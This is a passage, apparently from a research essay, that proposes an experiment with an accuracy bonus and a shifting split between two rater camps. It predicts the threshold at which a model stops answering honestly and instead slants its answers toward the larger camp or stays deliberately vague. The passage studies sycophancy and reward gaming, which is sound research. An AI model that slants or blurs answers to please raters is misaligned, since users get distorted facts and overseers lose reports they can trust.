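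Such an experiment could distinguish the versions of the camera example. Suppose the accuracy bonus is 0.3 and researchers gradually change the split between the camps from 50/50 to 90/10. If the camps demand strong support, honesty should be possible until the larger camp exceeds 65% of the pool, after which the model should slant its answers towards that camp. If the camps are easily satisfied and don't infer anything from evasion, the model should be vague in both states until the larger camp reaches 85%. Beyond that, it should state facts that the larger camp welcomes and be vague about the rest (own arithmetic).
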